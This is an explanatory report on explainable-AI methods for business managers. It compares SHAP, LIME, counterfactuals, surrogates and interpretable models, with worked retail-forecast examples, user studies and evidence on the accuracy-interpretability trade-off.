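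The one clear improvement is hard to interpret. The group that improved started with the lowest score in the table, although random assignment should have made it similar to the other groups with high AI knowledge. Kalff and Simbeck note this themselves, and part of the gain may be a return to normal. No group saw the plain version twice, so it can't be ruled out that fatigue lowered some of the second scores, although fatigue would not explain why results differed so much among the three explanations. The managers also made no hiring decisions, so the study measures only how well they read a dashboard.

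### Executives and auditors make other decisions

The allocator decides on one shipment, while the executive who approves the system decides whether to buy it, which stores should use it and when to withdraw it. The system's reasons for recommending 57 jackets this week will rarely change the executive's decisions. A comparison with the retailer's current method across many stores might, if it includes overrides and staff time. The executive also needs to see the system's objective, because someone senior has to decide what a lost sale is worth to the firm.

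An executive may also have to choose between displays for different departments. A risk-neutral firm can compare the expected gains in money. For a firm that dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that two standard measures can disagree. The first is the increase in expected utility, a score that accounts for the dislike of risk, and the second is the most a department should pay for the information. In the paper's example, two departments have the same attitude to risk, yet the first measure can favour one department's information while the second favours the other's. The paper advises against comparing departments by expected utility when attitude to risk matters, so the executive should ask each department for the most it would pay for the information.

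A risk or audit team decides whether to let the system continue, order a correction or investigate further. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat auditing as a decision problem of its own. In their example, the auditor has to identify the fault in the training data that caused a model to malfunction, and an explanation is useful if it helps her identify the right one.

An auditor at the retailer needs to be able to reconstruct past decisions, which requires a record of the inputs, the model version, the recommendation, any override and the allocator's reason for it. She also needs results broken down by store or, in hiring, by applicant group, because a fault that affects one store or group may not show in the average. If allocators override the system in 40% of cases, she needs to know whether their quantities came closer to demand than the system's before she can tell if that rate is a concern.

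## What can explanation methods tell a manager about a black-box model?

Most explanation methods feed a black-box model many versions of the same case and record how its output changes. They don't need the model's code, so a firm can use them on software it has bought. They describe how the model behaves, which may differ from how customers behave.

To compare five common methods, suppose the jacket forecast depends only on whether there is a promotion and whether there is a holiday.

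| | No holiday | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 40 | 42 |
| Promotion | 46 | 50 |

Next week has both a promotion and a holiday, so the forecast is 50 jackets. In this model, a promotion adds six jackets in an ordinary week and eight in a holiday week. An allocator who could see the whole table would need no other explanation, but for a model with 18 yes-or-no inputs the table would have 262,144 entries. Each explanation method summarises the table differently and leaves something out.

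### Shapley values: how much did each input contribute?

An allocator may want to know why the forecast is 10 jackets higher than in a week with neither event. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method for answering such questions. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the forecast, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

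If the promotion comes first, it adds six jackets to the forecast of 40, and the holiday then adds four to bring it to 50. If the holiday comes first, it adds two and the promotion adds eight. On average, the promotion contributes seven jackets and the holiday three, which together make up the 10-jacket increase.

For a model with N inputs, the contribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ].

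The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when j joins the inputs in S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs this share is always 1/2, so the contributions are

promotion: 1/2 × (46 − 40) + 1/2 × (50 − 42) = 7

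holiday: 1/2 × (42 − 40) + 1/2 × (50 − 46) = 3.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has a certain set of desirable properties. For example, the contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, and an input's contribution never falls if a change to the model makes that input matter more.

Although the contributions add up exactly to the forecast, an allocator can't always subtract one to find what the model would forecast without that input. Suppose head office cancels next week's promotion. Subtracting its contribution gives 50 − 7 = 43, but the model forecasts 42 for a holiday week without a promotion. The 7 is an average of what a promotion adds with and without a holiday, and next week has a holiday, when a promotion adds 8.

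The difference is only one jacket here, but it can be much larger. Suppose the forecast were 50 in a week with both events and 40 in any other week. Each event would get a contribution of 5, but cancelling the promotion would cut the forecast by 10. To find the forecast without the promotion, an allocator should rerun the model with the promotion cancelled.

Researchers make this mistake too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among the misreadings found in published papers. In the user study behind *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of a contribution as a guide to how to change the input.

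The sign of a contribution can also mislead. Suppose the retailer usually discounts jackets by 20% and next week's discount is only 10%. If the explanation compares next week with a usual week, the discount gets a negative contribution because it is smaller than normal. An allocator could conclude that the discount is hurting sales, although removing it would lower the forecast further.

Contributions also depend on the baseline. The calculation above starts from a week with neither event, but SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction. If the store runs promotions in half of all weeks, and a fifth of weeks have a holiday whether or not there is a promotion, the average forecast is 43.6. The promotion then contributes 3.6 jackets and the holiday 2.8, even though the model and its forecast of 50 have not changed. A display that shows "promotion: +3.6" is of little use unless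 it also states the baseline.

Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of inputs, so most software approximates them. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose approximation assumes that the inputs are independent. A shop's inputs rarely are, so the calculation may include a forecast for a December week with July temperatures. That meaningless forecast then affects the contributions the allocator sees.

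### LIME: how does the model behave near this case?

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the black box with a simple formula that only has to match it on cases similar to the one being explained. The software makes altered copies of next week's data, for example without the promotion or with slightly colder weather, and gets the black box's forecast for each. It then fits the formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to those forecasts, giving the most influence to the copies that are most like the original. The allocator sees the weights in that sum.

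The jacket example has only three possible copies. If all four weeks count equally, the best-fitting sum gives the promotion seven jackets and the holiday three, the same as the Shapley values. If the week with neither event, which is the least like next week, counts for almost nothing, the promotion's figure approaches eight and the holiday's approaches four. These are the effects of removing one event and keeping the other, so they suit an allocator who is worried about a cancellation. But they add up to 12, and there are only 10 extra jackets to explain. The result depends on how close a copy must be to next week to count, which is decided by whoever sets up the software.

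The copies are also a random sample, and *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) points out that this makes the explanations unstable. An allocator who runs LIME twice on the same forecast may get two different explanations.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on a readable model of heart-disease risk, for which the researchers could calculate the true importance of every input. With 500 samples, a general-purpose version of SHAP produced a ranking of the inputs that had a correlation of 0.87 with the true ranking (1 would be a perfect match). LIME's correlation stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and it found about six of the ten most important inputs (an overlap score of 0.45). These tests measured importance across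 the whole model, but LIME is designed to explain single cases, so it may do better there than these figures suggest.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have altered the output, which suits a manager facing a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the software books a second delivery whenever the forecast is above 45 jackets. The forecast would be 46 without the holiday, still enough for a second delivery, but only 42 without the promotion. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that cancelling the promotion would remove the second delivery.

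Feature attributions can't replace this. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that an input with a large weight in the prediction may have no effect on the decision. For example, if the software books the delivery whenever the forecast is above 41 jackets, it will still do so without the promotion, even though the promotion contributes seven of the 10 extra jackets. The decision would change only if both events were removed.

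Which change counts as smallest is a matter of judgement when the inputs have different units. A $5 price cut and a two-degree fall in temperature might each bring the forecast to 55, but a useful explanation would mention the price because the retailer can't change the weather. In hiring, a counterfactual might tell a rejected applicant that she would have passed with two more years of experience. This holds for today's model with her other details unchanged, but in two years she will have a different job history and the employer may have a different model.

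A counterfactual also doesn't show how an input affected the original forecast. To raise the jacket forecast to 60, for example, it might call for a bigger discount even though the present discount already raises the forecast. Four participants in the *Explanation Navigator* study thought a counterfactual did show an input's original effect. One reasoned that an input that had to increase must have lowered the original result.

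### Surrogates and partial dependence: how does the model behave overall?

An executive deciding where to use the system is more interested in its general behaviour than in a single forecast, such as 50 jackets for next week. A surrogate model can summarise that behaviour. Developers train it on the black box's outputs for many cases, then measure its fidelity to the black box on other cases. A firm could also forecast with the surrogate itself if it accepts any loss of accuracy.

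For the jackets, the best surrogate that simply adds up effects is

forecast = 39.5 + 7 (if there is a promotion) + 3 (if there is a holiday).

The surrogate misses each of the black box's four forecasts by only half a jacket, so its fidelity looks excellent. But suppose the retailer can afford one promotion this month and wants to know whether to run it in the holiday week. The black box forecasts that the promotion would sell eight more jackets in that week and six more in any other. The surrogate forecasts seven more in either case, so it hides the difference the retailer needs to see to make this decision.

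A partial-dependence plot shows how the average forecast changes with one input. The software takes all past weeks, sets the price to $80 in every one, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the model's forecasts. It repeats this at $90, $100 and so on, and plots the averages. The plot for the promotion has only two points. If a fifth of weeks have a holiday, the average forecast is 46.8 jackets with a promotion in every week and 40.4 with none, a difference of 6.4.

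No actual week has a difference of 6.4, because the model adds either six or eight. Averaging can also hide an effect entirely. If rain raises forecasts by five jackets in shopping centres and lowers them by five in an equal number of high-street shops, the plot will be flat and rain will appear not to matter. To avoid this, developers can draw a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Users can misread these curves too. All the participants in the *Explanation Navigator* study tried to rank the inputs by importance from the slope or shape of their curves, which do not show importance.

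The methods give the allocator and her managers several different answers about the same promotion.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the promotion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, compared with a week with neither event | How do the 10 extra jackets divide between the events? | 7 jackets | The forecast if the promotion is cancelled |
| Shapley value, compared with the average week | Why is this forecast above average? | 3.6 jackets | The forecast if the promotion is cancelled |
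| LIME, using only the closest copies | How does the forecast respond to a change near this case? | About 8 jackets | How the model behaves in other weeks |
| Counterfactual | What would remove the second delivery? | Cancelling the promotion | How much each input contributed |
| Surrogate | What simple rule resembles the model? | 7 jackets in any week | The larger effect in holiday weeks |
| Partial dependence | How much does a promotion change the average forecast? | 6.4 jackets | The effect in a particular week |

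### Why none of these is a claim about customers

Every number in the table describes the model's behavior, and the model may attribute to the promotion sales that cold weather caused. Rerunning the model without the promotion correctly shows that its forecast would be 42, but the store might still sell 47 jackets. An allocator who trusted the what-if answer would then ship five jackets too few.

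*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that no standard attribution method supports a causal claim without strong extra assumptions. Someone has to specify separately which things cause which, for example that cold weather affects both the timing of promotions and jacket sales. A retailer can also test whether a promotion raises sales by running it in a random half of its stores and comparing their sales with those of the other half.

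### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all accepted that the numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they were concerned when methods disagreed about which inputs matter most, in what order, and whether an input counts for or against the outcome. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

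The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 inputs. LIME and SHAP disagreed much less on photographs, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

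Four of the six methods work only on models such as neural networks, so a retailer whose forecasts come from decision trees is more likely to face a disagreement between SHAP and LIME. Some disagreements are harmless, such as seven jackets versus eight, which are both correct answers to different questions. But if one method shows that the promotion raises the forecast and another shows that it lowers it, the allocator cannot use either result until someone finds out why they differ.

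Practitioners seem to have no good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare managers some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for a language model's internal components by intervening on those components. In one set of tests, the rankings from SHAP and two other methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of the interventions.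 Business forecasting is a very different setting, but the same kind of check is easy there. If two methods disagree about whether the promotion affects the forecast, a developer can switch off that input and see whether the forecast changes.

Even a single method can give different explanations of essentially the same information, depending on how developers encode the inputs (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, 2025). For example, a retailer could record temperature in degrees or as "cold", "mild" and "warm", and the choice might change how important the weather appears.

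### Misreading and manipulation

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults in a model. They planted six common problems in census data on people's incomes and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with either SHAP or a readable model that came with its own charts. The participants found an average of 2.5 of the problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

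For one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One participant who used the readable model accepted the jump, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. These figures combine both tools, but participants using SHAP read their charts less accurately than those using the readable model. Some participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but were no less willing to deploy it.

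The participants had to judge an unfamiliar model from prepared charts, so they may have done worse than they would with their own data. But they were also specialists with access to a tutorial, and most managers have neither advantage.

Recent work suggests that SHAP charts are still hard to read. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, participants found the charts' layout confusing, and two thought the explanations might mislead people. Others thought the explanations could at least show customers where to inquire further.

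Developers can also make explanations mislead on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can make a model that discriminates by race or gender look harmless in both kinds of explanation. An employer that buys hiring software therefore shouldn't accept a vendor's SHAP chart as proof of fairness, and should do its own comparison of the results for different groups of applicants.

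### A factory that acted on its explanations

The best evidence that explanation methods can help a business comes from a semiconductor factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with Hitachi ABB, whose transistor chips go through 200 production processes. Some chips fail the final inspection, and with so many processes it is hard to tell which one damaged them.

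The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch, such as gas flow, pressure and particle count. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict the yield, the share of chips that pass. They then used a fast version of SHAP to divide each batch's predicted yield among the measurements. This took about a second for the whole training set on an office computer. To measure a process's importance, they averaged the size of each measurement's contribution across batches, ignoring its sign, and added up the averages for all the measurements in that process.

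Most processes hardly mattered. The two that mattered most were implantation, which changes the chip's electrical properties, and etching, which removes material from its surface. The engineers could not adjust the measurements directly, but each step could run on several machines. The researchers therefore averaged the contributions by machine and found that some machines had strongly negative values.

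They then tested the machines on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which the factory cuts its chips. Four groups of six wafers each went through a different combination of machines, with every other process the same. The company kept its real yields secret by reporting them on a scale from 0 (its worst past batch) to 100 (its best).

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield (0–100 scale) |
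|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | 38.2 |
| Better | Worse | 50.6 |
| Worse | Better | 85.7 |
| Better | Better | 86.0 |

The first row is an unusually bad case because it combines poor machines at both steps. The company found that the loss from failed chips was 21.7% lower for the last group than for its average past batch. This figure comes from six wafers in one batch, but the engineers also found plausible physical causes. The worse implantation machines were prone to stray particles, and the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers.

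Hitachi ABB then used the method on another chip with a low yield and changed two etching processes. The loss was 51.3% lower in the two months after June 2020 than from February to June. This time the company had no comparison group, so other changes at the factory could have contributed.

The experiment also shows why a step's importance score should not be read as the gain from changing its machine. SHAP had ranked the implantation step well above the etching step, but changing the etching machine alone raised the yield by 47.5 points, against 12.4 for the implantation machine. The factory had used its worse implantation machines more often in the past, so they accounted for more of the variation in its records. The gains were also not additive, since a better machine at one step cannot save a chip that the machine at the other step ruins.

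SHAP's contribution to the success is harder to judge. Simpler methods did worse on the same data. A linear model picked out a single measurement from the implantation step and missed the etching step, while a single decision tree failed to flag an etching machine that the experiment showed to be harmful. But no group of engineers had the same data and time without SHAP. The researchers also stress that their method finds correlations, and that only an experiment can confirm an improvement. The method also can't find a cause that never varies, such as an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature.

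### Grouping inputs into business categories

An engineer can do little with 3,614 separate contributions, but she can use a ranking of 200 processes to decide where to look. Retailers can simplify explanations in the same way. Bain, a consultancy, describes a national retail chain's demand forecast, which used thousands of additional inputs. The retailer's staff helped sort the inputs into natural business groups, such as price, and the analysts calculated the importance of each group instead of each input. Bain reports that they could quickly spot predicted falls in sales and the main reasons for them without too many false alarms. Bain gives no figures and is describing its own project.

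Grouping helps most when several inputs carry similar information. If each of the last 16 weeks of sales contributes 0.4 jackets, none of them looks important, but "recent sales" as a group contributes 6.4. Grouping can also hide effects that cancel out. If the store's own price adds six jackets to the forecast and a competitor's price takes away six, "pricing" will show zero. Senoner and colleagues avoided this by ignoring the signs when they added up contributions. This works for ranking processes but doesn't show whether a group raised or lowered the forecast. An allocator's screen could show the net figure for each group and let her open the group to see its inputs.

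## How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model?

The loss of accuracy is usually small on tables of business records, often around one percentage point, but it is very large on a few datasets. It increases when a firm insists on a simpler model, and it has probably increased since 2024 because the best black-box models have improved. It is usually much larger for images and free text.

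### Why there can be a loss

Training software searches a set of candidate models for the one that best fits past records. A firm that insists on a readable model removes candidates from the set. The best of those that remain may fit the records as well as the best of the full set, but cannot fit them better. In symbols, if S is the set of readable models and L is a larger set that contains it,

lowest training error in S ≥ lowest training error in L.

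A flexible model's accuracy advantage over a readable one is assured only on the records used for training. On new data, the readable model may do just as well or better, because the flexible model also learns chance patterns in its training records.

Suppose the clothing retailer has 100 weeks of jacket sales. Fifty were ordinary weeks, 30 had only a promotion, 18 had only a holiday and two had both. In one of those two, a school happened to buy 10 extra jackets. A model that learns a separate forecast for each kind of week averages those two weeks, so it will forecast five jackets too many for every future holiday promotion. A model that adds a promotion effect to a holiday effect estimates both effects mostly from the other 98 weeks, so the school's order raises its forecast by only about one jacket.

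The simpler, additive model does worse if customers respond more strongly to promotions in holiday weeks, because it cannot learn this pattern. The flexible model would learn it if the data included enough holiday promotions. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 survey of the field, lists similar conditions for complex models to be more accurate: the true relationship is complex, the records cover a wide range of values, and there are enough records.

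Developers can also decide in advance how much accuracy they will give up for simplicity. Rudin gives a formula for choosing a tree or a list of rules:

minimise (share of past cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model).

Size is the number of rules, or of end points in a tree, and λ is the extra error the developer will accept to remove one. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

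*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the trade-off more generally by measuring how accuracy improves as a model gains simple parts. Suppose a lender's best single rule gets 20% of cases wrong, its best three rules 14%, its best seven 12.5%, and its best black box 12%. Compared with the black box, limiting the model to seven rules adds half a percentage point to the error rate, and limiting it to three adds two points. A figure for lost accuracy therefore means little unless the limit on the model is also stated.

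### Rules, points and curves

A short decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions and gives a prediction at the end of each path. A rule list is a tree that stops at the first "yes". Rudin's example of a rule list predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

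A points-based score adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. Another of Rudin's examples, for arrest within three years, has five items. A person gains a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, while someone aged 40 or over loses a point. The remaining items also concern past arrests. The total gives the risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
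|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A judge could calculate a score from whole-number points by hand, but finding the best points is a hard computing problem. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers tends to make the scores less accurate.

Generalised additive models (GAMs) are more flexible. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

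prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve learned from the data. In a jacket forecast, the temperature curve might be flat above 15 degrees and rise steeply as the temperature drops below five. An allocator can look at each curve separately, because the effect of temperature is the same whatever the other inputs are.

The same property limits the model's accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance on data in which combinations of several inputs matter most. Developers can recover some of that performance by adding terms for pairs of inputs, which can be shown as coloured maps. The black-box jacket model from the previous section forecast 40 jackets in an ordinary week, 46 with a promotion, 42 with a holiday and 50 with both. Adding the separate effects of the promotion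 (6) and the holiday (2) to 40 gives only 48 for a week with both, so a GAM needs a pair term that adds 2 more jackets to match all four forecasts.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this kind. Boosting builds a model out of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosted trees can combine any inputs, so nobody can follow the total. In an EBM, each tree may use only one input:

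1. The software starts with a constant forecast, such as the average of 45 jackets, and calculates its error for every past week.
2. It fits a small tree to those errors using temperature alone. If the forecast was five jackets too low in cold weeks, it adds a small part of that, say half a jacket, to the temperature curve for cold weeks.
3. It recalculates the errors, does the same for the next input, and goes round all the inputs many times.
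4. It then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors and fits pair terms in the same way.

In an explainable boosting machine, the thousands of trees that use temperature add up to one temperature curve. The curves that explain the model are the same ones it uses to make predictions. Greenwell's *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* describes these explanations as exact, whereas post-hoc explanations are usually approximate.

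An exact explanation can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair maps from EBMs and similar models have contours too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair map to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair maps.

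### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of past offences, once analysts have prepared the data well. She also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

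Rudin's main argument is that benchmarks usually compare methods on a fixed dataset, but in practice analysts look at the results, fix problems in the data and train the model again. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions. These corrections improved the predictions far more than the choice of method did, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

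Complicated models may also lose accuracy in everyday use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three has a 3% chance. Benchmarks that test complicated and interpretable models on the same clean data don't measure this difference.

Rudin also argues that when many different models predict about equally well on a dataset, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Because this is only likely, a firm still has to look for such a model and may not find one.

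Critics usually reply that Rudin's conditions don't always hold, because some relationships are complicated and some firms have enough data to learn them. A team can also use a readable model to find errors in its data and then train a black box on the corrected data, so the New York example supports using a readable model during development more clearly than using one for the final predictions. Rudin accepts that black boxes can help set a baseline. She says she has not found a high-stakes application that needs one, but her experience comes mainly from fields such as criminal justice, healthcare and energy, where experts can help build meaningful inputs.

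Building interpretable models costs money. Rudin acknowledges that it can take considerable effort and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, but a retailer that needs forecasts for thousands of products may reasonably decide that it is not worth it for those forecasts.

A credit competition gave her position some support. In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, asked teams to predict whether borrowers would repay home-equity loans and to explain their black-box models. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. INSEAD Knowledge, apparently referring to this model, reports that it was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box and simple enough for an average bank customer to understand. But credit records are a favourable case for readable models, because the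 industry has spent decades turning borrowers' histories into meaningful inputs.

### The "almost 70 percent" claim

The claim that firms can usually avoid the trade-off comes from INSEAD Knowledge and related business articles by Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens. It rests on a study that Evgeniou and Martens did with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, but the study's headline figure seems to show the opposite.

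The three researchers used 90 datasets from a public collection, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. They trained three kinds of interpretable model: decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression, which weights the inputs to estimate a probability. They limited each model to seven elements, a number taken from research on short-term memory. The black boxes were random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), neural networks and support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between groups of cases). The researchers also counted trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements as black boxes.

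For each dataset, the researchers compared the best black box with the best interpretable model. They mainly used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few. On some, the interpretable model was much better.

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| The study | The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 68.89% of datasets |
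| INSEAD Knowledge | For almost 70% of datasets, an interpretable model "could be used without sacrificing accuracy" |

The study's figure corresponds to 62 of the 90 datasets. Read strictly, it means that an interpretable model avoided any loss of accuracy on only the other 28 (31%).

The two statements can both be true if "without sacrificing accuracy" allows for a small loss. Almost 70% of the 90 datasets is about 62. The interpretable model lost no accuracy on 28 of these, so the black box must have won on the other 34 by too little to matter. This is plausible, because the study found that most gaps were small. But INSEAD Knowledge does not say how small a loss it ignored, and it would be a coincidence for the two percentages to match so closely. The authors may have reversed the figure by mistake. Either way, interpretable models did not match or beat black boxes on 70% of datasets.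 INSEAD Knowledge also concludes that simple models perform "just as well" in the majority of cases, which overstates the study's results.

The 68.89% figure has flaws that could bias it in different directions. The study included no gradient-boosted trees, which are among the strongest methods for this kind of data, so it probably underestimated how well black-box models can perform. But its limit of seven elements was strict, and a GAM with 12 curves would have counted as too large even though many analysts would call it readable.

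The researchers also chose the best interpretable model and the best black box by their scores on the test data, so a lucky score could win. The black boxes had more chances at one, because the study had up to six kinds of black box and three kinds of interpretable model. If every model had a true accuracy of 80%, the models' errors were unrelated, and the test had 100 cases, the best of three would score about 83% on average and the best of six about 85%. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but it could still decide the winner where the gap is narrow.

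The study's advice on noisy data also conflicts with its analysis. In the analysis, black boxes had a bigger advantage when a straight line could not easily separate the "yes" and "no" cases, and a smaller one when more of the data was irrelevant noise, perhaps because they learn some of the noise. Yet the study recommends trying a black box when the data is noisy and needs complex modelling. INSEAD Knowledge instead advises that simple models tend to work well on noisy data, which fits the analysis better.

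Its other advice is sound. Firms should start with an interpretable model, train a black box for comparison, and keep the black box only if the gain in accuracy matters. Where the black box is more accurate, they can also try a surrogate model, which on average predicted slightly better than an interpretable model trained directly on the data.

### What happens when the limit is looser?

Generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a curve for each input, come closer to the accuracy of black boxes than models with seven elements do. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with five black boxes, including two kinds of boosted trees, and with two simpler methods, decision trees and linear models. They used 20 datasets and tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 training runs. Half the datasets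 involved predicting a category and half a quantity, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026).

Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data, meaning that a more readable model is not always less accurate. This is a weaker claim than saying that interpretability never reduces accuracy. Twenty datasets are also too few to show how often a firm would encounter one of the rare large losses in accuracy.

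A much larger body of evidence compares GAMs with neural networks. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though their advantage narrowed over time. Most of the networks were basic, however, and boosted trees would have been a harder test for GAMs.

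Dimitriadis and colleagues ran that test on 300 datasets, comparing a GAM with pair terms that they built against about 30 other methods, including the leading boosted trees. Without any tuning, their model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories, and its accuracy was broadly similar to that of the best methods. But it includes a term for every pair of inputs, so a model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and 190 pair maps to read. A manager could look up any one of them but could hardly keep the whole model in mind.

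The researchers also tested what happens when new cases differ from past ones, as when a retailer sets a price it has never charged before. They removed whole regions of the data from training, then tested the models on those regions and measured R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. On 18 of 22 datasets, R² fell less for the GAM than for LightGBM, a popular kind of boosted tree. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of it, and the median is 0.12. Most benchmarks test models on cases that closely resemble the training data, so they may overstate how much accuracy a firm entering a new market would lose by using an interpretable model.

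*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) can help a firm that has already decided to use an interpretable model choose which one to try. It compares nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79. It includes no black-box models, so its results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable one.

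Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first at predicting quantities. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was close behind, and the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. Linear models did worst when the relationships were not straight lines, but all the methods performed similarly when a single input was strongly related to the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods had no stable order. The researchers could not predict from a dataset's properties which method would do best, so a firm that predicts loan defaults has to try several.

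They also found that some interpretable models take much longer to train. Software that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about 100 times as long as software that builds an ordinary tree. The trees it found were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The extra training time hardly matters for a model that a lender retrains once a year, but it might matter for a retailer that retrains thousands of forecasts every night.

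These benchmarks all define interpretability by the form of the model. Researchers working in two public-policy settings instead measured people's understanding by asking them to predict a model's output and identify its most important input. People understood black-box models about as well as interpretable ones, and extra information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse them. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues, who missed most of the planted faults, had similar trouble even with a readable model. A firm can therefore give up accuracy for an interpretable model and still not get one that its managers understand.

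### Interpretable models against the best black boxes of 2026

Most of the comparisons above treat boosted trees or neural networks as the best black boxes. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken them on many datasets. These are large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. The user gives the model a table of past cases, and it predicts outcomes for new cases without being retrained.

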